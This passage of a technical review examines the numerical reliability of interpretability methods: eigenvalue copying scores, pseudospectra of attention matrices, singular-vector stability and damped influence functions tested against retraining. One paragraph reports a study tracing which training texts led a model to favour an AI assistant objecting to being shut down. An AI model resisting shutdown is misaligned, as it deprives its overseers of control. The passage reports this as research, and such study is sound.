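which is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue λᵢ is positive, −1 if every one is negative, and typically near 0 for a random matrix. People still use this method. For example, the forum post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* applies the eigenvalue test to every head of a small model to find one that copies.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) computes the score for a model with eight tokens, one layer and two heads. The model reads two names, one of which then appears again, and must output the other, which it does perfectly. Adhikari labels the first head as copying because of its value-output eigenvalues. In the second head, half the eigenvalues are positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts. The query-key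 matrices scored −0.06 and −0.65. The paper describes the score as the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which can't be negative. If all the eigenvalues are real, a score of s means that the positive ones make up (1 + s)/2 of the total magnitude.

The first head's output also supports Adhikari's label, because it points towards the sum of the two names. In a larger model, the copying score may be the only evidence. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry here is a token's effect on its own score. A positive copying score therefore means only that tokens raise their own scores on average. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−1, 3) has two eigenvalues of 1 and a copying score of 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such cases exist and treated positive eigenvalues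 as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

### How a tiny change alters the score

The matrix with rows (0.01, 10) and (0, 0.01) has two eigenvalues of 0.01, so its copying score is also 1. "Copying" is already a poor description, because attending to the first token raises that token's score by 0.01 and the second token's by 10. Changing the lower-left entry from 0 to 0.0001, a hundred-thousandth of the matrix's largest singular value, moves the eigenvalues to 0.01 ± √(10 × 0.0001), or about 0.042 and −0.022. The trace stays at 0.02, but the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values roughly triples, so the score falls to about 0.32.

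Ordinary rounding can even make the copying score undefined. Rounding never changes a zero, but if we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the original matrix becomes one with rows (−4.99, 5) and (−5, 5.01), which has no zeros. Its eigenvalues are still both 0.01. Bfloat16 rounds both rows to (−5, 5), so both eigenvalues of the stored matrix are zero and the copying score is 0/0.

This can't happen to a normal matrix, a matrix M that satisfies MMᵀ = MᵀM (for complex matrices, with the conjugate transpose). Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and a change of size ε, measured by its largest singular value, moves no eigenvalue by more than ε. If we replace the 10 in the example with 0, the matrix is normal, and changing any entry by 0.0001 leaves the score within 0.0001 of 1.

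The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not all perpendicular, and they can be nearly parallel. If the columns of V are eigenvectors of M and the diagonal matrix D contains the eigenvalues, then M = VDV⁻¹, which requires V to be invertible. *Spectral Properties of Random Perturbations of Non-Normal Toeplitz Matrices* (Basak, 2025) gives the standard bound that, after a change of size ε, every eigenvalue lies within κ(V)ε of an original one, where κ(V) is the condition number of V. The bound does not depend on the condition number of M. The example matrix has only one eigenvector direction, so V cannot be invertible and no bound of this form exists. If we raise the matrix's lower-right entry to 0.011, an invertible V exists, but its condition number is about 20,000. The bound then allows a change of 0.0001 to move an eigenvalue by up to 2, although the change above moves them by only about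 0.03.

The ε-pseudospectrum of M describes this sensitivity more precisely. It is the set of all numbers that are eigenvalues of M + E for some change E smaller than ε. Equivalently, it is the set of all z for which the smallest singular value of zI − M is below ε. For a normal matrix, it consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues, but for a non-normal matrix it can be much larger. Basak's example is an N-by-N matrix with 1s just above the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. All its eigenvalues are zero, but putting ε in the bottom-left corner moves them to a circle of radius ε^(1/N). With N = 64, the width of a GPT-2 head, an ε of 10⁻⁷ gives a radius of 0.78.

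### Which matrix to perturb

A token-by-token matrix is too large for an eigenvalue routine, so software typically multiplies the factors in a different order to get a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, warns that the small matrix need not have the same pseudospectrum. For example, the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 1) is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding 0.0001 to its lower-left entry changes its eigenvalues from 0 to ±0.01. Multiplying the factors in the other order gives the single number 0, which the same change moves by only 0.0001.

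The small matrix is nevertheless the better choice for testing copying scores, provided one perturbs the weights and then recomputes it. Changing both factors of the example by 0.0001 moves the nonzero eigenvalue to at most 0.0002. The jump to ±0.01 requires a rank-2 matrix, which no change to this head's weights could produce. The test is still necessary because the 64-by-64 matrix can be strongly non-normal.

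Another option is to replace M with its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, which is always normal and has the same trace. Its eigenvalues are all positive only if attending to any combination of tokens raises that combination's score. In the example with the 10, the eigenvalues are 5.01 and −4.99. The copying score is 0.002 before and after the small change, which fits a head that hardly copies.

*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) studies the symmetric parts of query-key products. In 76 to 99 percent of heads, depending on the model, the symmetric part accounted for a larger share of the product's squared size than in random matrices. The positive eigenvalues were roughly proportional to the absolute values of the negative ones. Counting the eigenvalues' signs would be uninformative, because the symmetric part of a rank-64 product in 768 dimensions almost always has 64 positive and 64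 negative eigenvalues, whatever the head does.

### Attention weights as non-normal matrices

Li's main experiments, from July 2026, concern attention weights rather than learned weights. For a text of n tokens, each head produces an n-by-n matrix whose rows sum to 1. A token can't attend to later ones, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, the weights that tokens place on themselves. Using criteria fixed in advance, Li tested whether eigenvalue analysis is insufficient or misleading for these matrices, and whether the pseudospectrum predicts behaviour that the eigenvalues don't.

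Eigenvalues might be misleading. Suppose, for example, that every token gives half its attention to the first token and half to the one before it. After 12 such layers, a token far enough into the text still receives 1/4,096 of its weight from the token 12 places back. Yet all the eigenvalues are zero except for a single 1, which suggests that only the first token matters after one layer.

Li measured non-normality with the Kreiss constant, which compares how far the pseudospectrum extends beyond the unit circle with the size of the perturbation. The constant is a lower bound on the largest norm reached by any power of the matrix. For texts of 128 tokens, the constant was √128 (about 11.314) for every attention matrix, trained or random. Causal masking alone produces this value, so it gives no information about what the model learned. Li therefore subtracted the matrix in which every token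 attends only to the first token, and analysed the remainder.

The main baseline shuffled each row of attention weights among the positions the token may attend to. This keeps the number and size of the large weights but randomizes their positions. In GPT-2 small, 125 of 144 heads had a significantly lower Kreiss constant than their shuffled versions, and 12 had a higher one. The corresponding counts were 330 and 38 of 384 heads in Pythia-410m, and 1,021 and 2 of 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. Most trained heads are less non-normal than their shuffled versions, mainly because they attend heavily to the first token.

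A GPT-2 head that almost always attends to the previous token had a Kreiss constant of 9.6, but shuffling its rows still gave 9.1, so concentrated attention and the matrix's triangular shape were enough to explain the high value. Two other GPT-2 heads differed from their shuffled versions. Repeatedly applying their matrices made the remainder grow to about 16 times unit size, at the 19th and 64th powers, while the remainder for every shuffled matrix was largest at the first power.

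Li also averaged the heads in each layer, multiplied the layers' remainders together, and compared the product's size with an estimate based on the largest eigenvalue in each layer. The table gives the actual size divided by the estimate.

| Model | Layers | Trained attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 29 million | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 7.4 million | 0.00075 |
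| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 130 billion | 0.00000006 |

Li states in the abstract that the error is absent in the shuffled matrices, but this is roughly true only for GPT-2. For Llama, the estimate for shuffled attention is too large by a factor of about 17 million. The results support a narrower claim, that eigenvalues greatly underestimate how long differences between tokens persist under trained attention but, in the two deeper models, not under shuffled attention. Shuffling also moves some large weights onto the diagonal by chance, which raises the eigenvalue estimate.

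These products leave out the skip connections, the feed-forward blocks and the value-output matrices. When Li included a simple form of skip connection for GPT-2, the actual size was 0.41 and the estimate was too small by a factor of about 300, compared with 29 million without it. Differences between tokens therefore persist in a more realistic model, but the eigenvalues still estimate their size poorly.

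Finally, Li tried to predict properties of heads from eigenvalue-based measures and from measures related to the pseudospectrum. The pseudospectrum-related measures improved predictions of how long differences persist in all three models, and of which heads attend to the previous token in two. They did not help identify induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Neither kind of measure predicted which heads matter most when removed. Li concludes that the original claim holds only for a limited set of questions. Those questions did not include copying scores, so the degree of non-normality in value-output matrices needs to be measured separately.

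### Giving meaning to singular vectors

Any matrix W is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where σᵢ is a singular value and uᵢ and vᵢ are singular vectors of unit length. Each term maps one direction to another, so it might be treated as a unit of meaning. In 2022, researchers multiplied singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's weight matrices by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. They judged about 70 to 80 percent of the 50 leading vectors in the later blocks to be interpretable. For one head, the token lists had themes of writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices produced no such themes.

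Others have extended the approach. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) treats the singular vectors of value-output products in CLIP as the directions a head reads and writes. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The leading vector in GPT-OSS favoured punctuation and common words, one in Gemma favoured English spellings from before the nineteenth century, and four in Qwen favoured Korean characters. Miyashita proposes using this analysis as a safety check before a model is released.

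A commenter on the 2022 work objected that singular vectors aren't unique when two singular values are equal. The two values then contribute σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) to the matrix, and this sum stays the same if u₁ and u₂ are rotated within their plane and v₁ and v₂ are rotated by the same angle in theirs, so only the planes are fixed. When the values are close but not equal, a small change in the matrix can produce different singular vectors.

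The matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 0.999) has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. The matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) has the same singular values, and each entry differs by only 0.001, but its singular vectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes. If the first axis favoured words for fruit and the second favoured cities, a researcher examining the second matrix would find one singular vector that favours both and another that contrasts them.

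### How far a singular vector can move

The Davis-Kahan theorem puts a limit on this rotation for symmetric matrices. Choose a group of eigenvalues, and let δ be the gap between them and all the others. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, give the version

sin θ ≤ π‖E‖ / δ,

where θ is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces of eigenvectors, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the change. The constant improves to π/2 if one measures the gap to the other eigenvalues after the change. Even then, guaranteeing a sine below 0.01 requires a gap about 157 times the size of the change.

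Wedin's theorem covers singular vectors of any matrix. *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, a 2020 monograph, states it for the subspaces of the r leading singular vectors. If ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σ_r − σ_(r+1), the distance between the old and new subspaces is at most

√2 max(‖EᵀU‖, ‖EV‖) / (σ_r − σ_(r+1) − ‖E‖),

where the columns of U and V are the original leading vectors in that monograph's notation. A single vector in the middle of the list needs a gap on both sides. In the fruit-and-cities example, the gap is 0.002 and ‖E‖ is 0.0014, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

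The 2022 researchers replied to the commenter that the singular values in their example weren't especially close, but declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6. If 64 values fell from 10 to 0.6, each about 4 percent below the previous one, the gap between neighboring values would shrink from about 0.44 at the top of the list to 0.03 at the bottom. This supports their reading of the leading vectors under small changes, but the last vectors would remain stable only under changes about a sixteenth as large.

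Both theorems describe the worst case. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound becomes loose or useless when the gap is not comparable to the noise, and proves sharper bounds for random noise. Two neighbouring eigenvectors mix by roughly uᵢᵀEuⱼ divided by the gap between their eigenvalues. For a random symmetric 768-by-768 matrix E with entries of typical size 1, uᵢᵀEuⱼ is also about 1, while ‖E‖ is about 55. Tran and Vu use this difference to prove a bound for moderate gaps, but its leading constant of 24 can make it weaker than the classical bound. With an eigenvalue of 100, a gap of 4 and a change of size 1, their bound exceeds 1, while the classical one gives 0.79.

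Miyashita's figures for Qwen allow a rough check. The first singular value is 135.43, and the next 19 fall from 22.88 to 14.31, with an average gap of 0.48. If bfloat16 rounding errors behave like independent noise, their combined size in this matrix is at most about 0.03. By the first inequality above, these errors could rotate a singular vector with average gaps on either side by no more than about 11 degrees, and probably much less. Larger changes to the weights are therefore a greater danger than rounding. A fine-tuning update only 2 percent as large as the second singular value would match the average gap, and two training runs could differ by far more.

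Miyashita compares models before and after fine-tuning. Qwen's second singular vector favoured brackets before and a mixture of languages afterwards, which Miyashita attributes to fine-tuning reassigning it. The vectors could also have rotated among themselves or changed places in the list. The paper cites the Davis-Kahan theorem to explain why leading vectors should mostly survive fine-tuning, but this requires a large gap between singular values as well as a small update.

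A sign flip is an even simpler possibility. Replacing uᵢ and vᵢ with −uᵢ and −vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Miyashita's code lists only the tokens with the highest entries in uᵢ, and a sign flip would replace them with the tokens that had the lowest. Listing the tokens with the highest and lowest entries, and matching vectors by the absolute value of their dot products, would rule this out.

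A readable list of tokens doesn't show that an individual singular vector is meaningful either. If all of a head's leading vectors concern writing and media, most rotations of them will too. The four Korean vectors in Qwen could likewise be arbitrary axes of one Korean subspace. The list would then describe the subspace correctly, but the individual vectors would have no special significance.

### Comparing subspaces

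Comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure overlap by summing the squared cosines of these angles. For 64-dimensional subspaces, the sum is 64 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the fruit-and-cities example, the old and new planes get the maximum score of 2, even though no old vector matches a new one.

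They also derive a random baseline, in which two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average overlap of 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. An overlap of 6 would therefore be far above chance. But they caution against using this baseline for significance tests, because even the measured distribution closest to it had a noticeably different spread.

As a practical test, they ranked pairs of GPT-2 heads by overlap to find heads that earlier researchers had linked to identifying indirect objects. The ranking averaged 0.395, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.265 for an older measure based on products of weight matrices. Overlap also did better on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B, but it did worse than three other similarity measures when comparing GPT-2's output matrices with later value matrices.

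A subspace has no preferred axes, so this approach can't label each vector separately. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead list the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the largest projections onto a head's subspace. This list doesn't depend on the choice of axes. For one GPT-2 head, it contained many political words, but the researchers couldn't tell from the list whether the head makes those words more likely.

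Ignoring overlap can also distort comparisons between decompositions. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) split Gemma-2-2B's weight matrices into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately. For each direction, they measured the share of a layer's actual output that lay along it, minus the share for a random direction. For the attention output matrix in layer 12, directions from the blocks averaged 0.202, while singular vectors of the whole matrix averaged 0.090. They conclude that the blocks give better directions.

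But the singular vectors of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1. With the paper's default settings there are eight of them, so their average share can't exceed 0.125. Their actual average of 0.090 means that together they account for about 72 percent of the output. The blocks' directions can average 0.202 only because they overlap, so some of the same output is counted more than once. A fair comparison would measure how much of the output lies in the subspace that each set of eight directions spans.

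## Retraining experiments on influence functions

Influence functions trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. They require the inverse of the Hessian of the training loss, which has a row and a column for every parameter and is the largest matrix that interpretability researchers try to invert. Researchers can check the predictions by removing some examples, retraining the model and seeing what changes.

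### What an influence function estimates

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss J(θ) over N examples. If we reduce z's weight by ε, training minimises J(θ) − εL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum θ(ε), the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*), where H is the Hessian of J. If H is invertible, then dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Setting ε = 1/N removes the example, so any quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test question, should change by about

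(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Researchers usually drop the 1/N and call the rest the influence score.

For example, if we fit a single number θ to N measurements, with half the squared error as the loss, then θ* is the average of the measurements and H = 1. The formula predicts that removing the measurement x changes the average by (θ* − x)/N. The true change is (θ* − x)/(N − 1), so with 100 measurements the estimate is 1 percent too small.

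Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They asked which training texts led a model to favour a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts merely shared short phrases with the reply. For the largest model, they included a scene in which the fictional computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The reliability of these findings depends on the accuracy of the approximate inverse used to compute them.

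### Why a network's Hessian is hard to invert

A model with two weights outputs w₁w₂x and is trained on the single input x = 1 with a target of 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the fit is perfect, and the Hessian of half the squared error has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The second is 0 because raising one weight and lowering the other can leave the output unchanged. If the target is 0.5 and training stops at the same weights, the Hessian has rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), with eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5. This Hessian is invertible, but the weights aren't at a minimum, so the derivation above doesn't apply.

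Transformers have many more redundant directions. As an earlier section explained, multiplying a head's W_Q by an invertible matrix and its W_K by the inverse transpose leaves the model's output unchanged, which gives 64² = 4,096 flat directions per head in GPT-2 small. At a minimum of the loss without weight decay, the Hessian would have about 590,000 zero eigenvalues from this cause alone.

Even logistic regression, whose loss is convex, can have a nearly singular Hessian. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) notes that each example contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999, and the curvature shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow.

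Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, one of two matrices that sum to it. G combines the first derivatives of the model's outputs with the curvature of the loss. The other matrix, which they drop, multiplies the model's remaining errors by the second derivatives of its outputs. G has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual language-model loss is. G can still be singular, as it is in both versions of the two-weight example, where both of its rows are (1, 1). Researchers therefore add damping and invert G + λI, whose eigenvalues are all at least λ.

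For a language model, G is far too large to store. The first feed-forward matrix in a GPT-2 small layer has 2.4 million entries, so its block of G has 5.6 trillion. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) omits interactions between layers and approximates each block using two small matrices, A and S. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input, and S is the average of δδᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For this layer, A and S together have about 10 million entries.

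Each eigenvalue of the approximate block is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S, so the block's condition number is the product of the condition numbers of A and S. The EK-FAC variant keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along the corresponding eigenvector.

### Damping as a filter

The influence score can be written as a sum over G's eigenvectors. Each term is the product of the query gradient's component (from ∇f), the training example's gradient component, and the weight 1/(c + λ), where c is the curvature along that eigenvector. The table shows this weight for three values of λ.

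| Curvature c | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0091 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.0100 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 91 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0100 |

Too little damping magnifies noise. Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 along the direction with curvature 10, and rounding gives each a component of 0.001 or −0.001 along the flat direction. With λ = 0.000001, the real contribution is 0.1 and the rounding errors contribute 1 or −1, so the score is 1.1 or −0.9, depending on whether the two errors have the same sign. With λ = 0.01, the rounding errors contribute 0.0001 or −0.0001.

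Too much damping removes the effect of curvature. Suppose the query's gradient has a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 10, and a component of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 0.001. Training examples A and B both have gradients of length 1, A's along the first direction and B's along the second. With damping λ = 0.01, A scores 0.1 and B scores 9.1. With λ = 100, A scores 0.0091 and B scores 0.0010, so the ranking reverses. These scores are about a hundredth of the plain dot products of the gradients, which are 1 and 0.1. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, note that the score reduces to plain gradient similarity as λ approaches infinity.

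Over-damping is a failure that is easy to miss because it tends to improve the results of numerical checks. In this example, the damped matrix has a condition number κ of 1.1, so any solver will solve the damped system accurately, with a tiny residual.

Influence functions are also related to whitening. For the usual language-model loss, G is the average of ggᵀ over gradients g for tokens sampled from the model, so these gradients have a mean square of c along a direction with curvature c. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, write the score as a dot product of gradients, each multiplied by the inverse square root of G + λI. This multiplication changes the mean square to c/(c + λ), which is close to 1 when c is much larger than λ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. Without damping (λ = 0), every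 direction with nonzero curvature would count equally, however small its gradients.

### Do better inverses predict retraining better?

Removing one example and retraining is a noisy test, because chance can change the result more than removing the example does. Researchers therefore often use the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They retrain the model on many random subsets, each typically half the training data, and average the outcomes for each subset over several random seeds. They predict each subset's outcome by adding up the influence scores of its examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, so it is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing. It doesn't test whether the predicted changes have the right size.

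Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, used this score to compare the exact Hessian with four approximations. They trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting, using 100 subsets and 50 seeds. The exact Hessian scored at least as high as G, followed in order by G without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Every method had lower scores and larger errors on deeper networks.

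They also applied each approximate inverse and then the true Hessian to training gradients, and measured how far the result was from the original gradients (the residual). The table shows how much each successive approximation contributed to the total increase in the residual and to the total drop in LDS, for a network of depth 8.

| Step | Residual, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Residual, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
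|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Drop interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Switch to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Switch to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

A better approximation generally meant better agreement with retraining, but the amount each step added to the residual poorly predicted how much agreement it lost. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with G added little to the residual but accounted for most of the lost agreement. Hong and colleagues state in their abstract that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of both the error and the lost influence quality, but in their tables, the switch from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for at most 46 percent of the lost LDS.

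They used no damping in this experiment. Instead, they discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, and they didn't vary this cutoff. The cutoff can remove different directions from each approximation, which may explain some of the differences. It also keeps small negative eigenvalues of the exact Hessian, and one of −0.0002 would get a weight of −5,000.

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a different source of error, the error from stopping an iterative solver early. LiSSA, a common solver, builds up the inverse from a series, one term at a time. They show that stopping after J steps of size α has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping λ. With α = 0.1 and J = 1,000, this adds 0.01, so a researcher who chose λ = 0.0001 would unknowingly be using about a hundred times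 that value.

Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the series, so that it usually converges in fewer than 200 steps. They tested it on tasks ranging from predicting the strength of concrete to fine-tuning GPT-2, for which they trained 1,000 models. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged influence scores over several training runs. For a convolutional image classifier, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

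Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter, using two small image classifiers and a damping of 0.0001. They kept only the directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Discarding low-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS. As the solver ran, the LDS also kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged. Low-curvature directions therefore contain information about retraining, and heavy damping can lose it. Heo and colleagues discard low-curvature directions to save storage, yet their method predicted the retraining of GPT-2 better than other compression methods did. The results are compatible because a direction whose curvature is far below the damping λ contributes little even when it is kept.

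Some disagreement between influence scores and retraining comes from interactions between training examples, not from conditioning. If a training set contains two near-copies of a text, removing either one changes little but removing both may change a lot, so adding their scores underestimates the effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a term for such interactions, which substantially improved agreement with retraining in all six settings tested.

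### A stable result without curvature

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which damping dominated. It compared several ways of approximating the inverse while tracing the predictions of models that process both images and text, using about 600 million of the models' parameters.

Conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that needs positive eigenvalues, failed visibly on the raw Hessian, where it kept encountering negative ones. The largest influence score rose from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten most influential examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160. G has no negative eigenvalues, but the solver's residuals still didn't fall reliably, even with substantial damping.

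The next experiment used the empirical Fisher matrix F, the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of 32 training examples. The curvature correction, which multiplies the test gradient by (F + λI)⁻¹, hardly changed the gradient's direction. The cosine between the original and corrected gradients was 0.987. All the usual checks nevertheless looked excellent. The relative residual was about 0.000001, the condition number of the small matrix that had to be inverted was 2.55, and a different set of 32 examples gave almost the same rankings, with a correlation of 0.993.

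The reason is that F has rank at most 32 in a space of 600 million dimensions. In every direction perpendicular to the 32 gradients, F + λI acts as λI. Applying its inverse to the test gradient q therefore gives q/λ minus some combination of those 32 gradients. Any training example whose gradient is perpendicular to all 32 gets a score equal to its gradient's dot product with q, divided by λ. Gradients of different examples were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.002. This also explains the reassuring checks. The small matrix contains the dot products of the 32 gradients, so it was almost diagonal and easy to invert. The rankings were stable because neither set of 32 examples had much effect on them.

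Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC, which estimates curvature in many more directions. In small tests where they could write out the full curvature matrix, its results had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact ones. They leave stronger tests against retraining to future work. EK-FAC's damping can also be too large. The cosine between its result and the original gradient would be a useful check, but it would also be near 1 if the true curvature were nearly uniform.

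### Tests on retrained language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) asked whether the texts with the highest influence scores are relevant to a language model's behaviour. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them from scratch without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong. For each question, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect one, to focus on the removed construction or fact, and counted how many of the top ten contained it.

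The proportion reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 51 percent for two other constructions and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". It was at most 35 percent for facts. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on one other construction, but did worse on the rest.

GradSim, one of the three influence methods they compared, uses gradient similarity with no curvature, which is the limit of infinite damping. It was consistently the weakest. K-FAC was best on all four constructions, and the third method, TrackStar, was best on facts. Curvature therefore seems to help, even if it doesn't make the scores reliable. The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC gave no clear improvement, unlike in Hong and colleagues' results.

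These percentages don't measure agreement with retraining, since a sentence can be influential without having the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such indirect evidence by retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used damped EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences without the phenomenon, about 2.5 percent of the training data. For every phenomenon in all five models, removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

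This is strong evidence that damped influence scores can identify large groups of sentences that matter. It doesn't show that individual scores are accurate. It also doesn't show that the inverse was necessary, because the comparison groups included random sentences and keyword matches but no sentences chosen by plain gradient similarity.

### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a defence of damped influence. They agree that it often predicts retraining poorly in neural networks, but argue that it accurately answers another question. Suppose we take a trained model with parameters θˢ and adjust them to give an example z slightly less weight, while keeping the model's predictions and parameters close to what they were. The new parameters minimise

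average of D(new outputs, old outputs) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where the average is over the training inputs. D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of difference derived from the loss. For squared error it is proportional to the squared difference between the outputs, and for the usual language-model loss it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. Bae and colleagues call the solution, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function.

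When ε is zero, θˢ is the minimum, whether or not the original training converged. The second derivative of the objective at θˢ is exactly G + λI. Repeating the derivation at the start of this section gives a rate of change of (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), which is the damped influence formula.

Bae and colleagues identify five reasons why influence scores differ from the results of retraining. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, and it doesn't penalise moving away from the old ones. If the original training stopped early, further training also changes the model for reasons unrelated to the removed example. The other two reasons, the linear approximation and solver error, had effects at least ten times smaller than the rest in most of their networks. They argue that influence scores are more useful than retraining in one respect, because the scores leave out the effect of further training.

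*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses this reinterpretation because the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. The reinterpreted score suits tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, but the review says it doesn't predict what the model would have been like without a given example. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

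The reinterpretation also makes λ part of the definition of the quantity being estimated. A λ of 100 still gives a well-posed problem, but its answer is nearly the same as a plain gradient dot product. A larger λ also keeps the new parameters closer to the old ones, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Agreement with the proximal response therefore can't show that damping has removed the effect of curvature, and may even improve when it has. Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against this response rather than against retraining, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the same reference for groups of examples. Such tests show that an approximation solves the chosen problem accurately, but the choice of λ still needs justification.

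### Avoiding the inverse

The simplest alternative is the plain gradient dot product, which doesn't use an inverse. It was the weakest method in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues note that influence functions computed with LiSSA have done worse than the dot product in some comparisons. A poor approximation of the inverse can therefore give worse results than omitting the inverse.

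Another approach, called unrolling, follows the effect of an example through the training steps. In gradient descent with step size η, a small change δ in the parameters becomes (I − ηH)δ one step later, and giving an example less weight adds a little more change at every step. If the gradients and the Hessian stayed constant for T steps, a direction with curvature c would get a total weight of

(1 − (1 − ηc)ᵀ) / c,

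where the superscript T is the number of steps, not a transpose. As c approaches zero, this weight approaches ηT instead of infinity. The formula is the same as for a solver that stops early, so finite training acts like damping of about 1/(ηT). For 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that is 0.01. This gives a reason for choosing a particular λ, and Wang and colleagues took their damping values in the main comparisons from an unrolling method called SOURCE.

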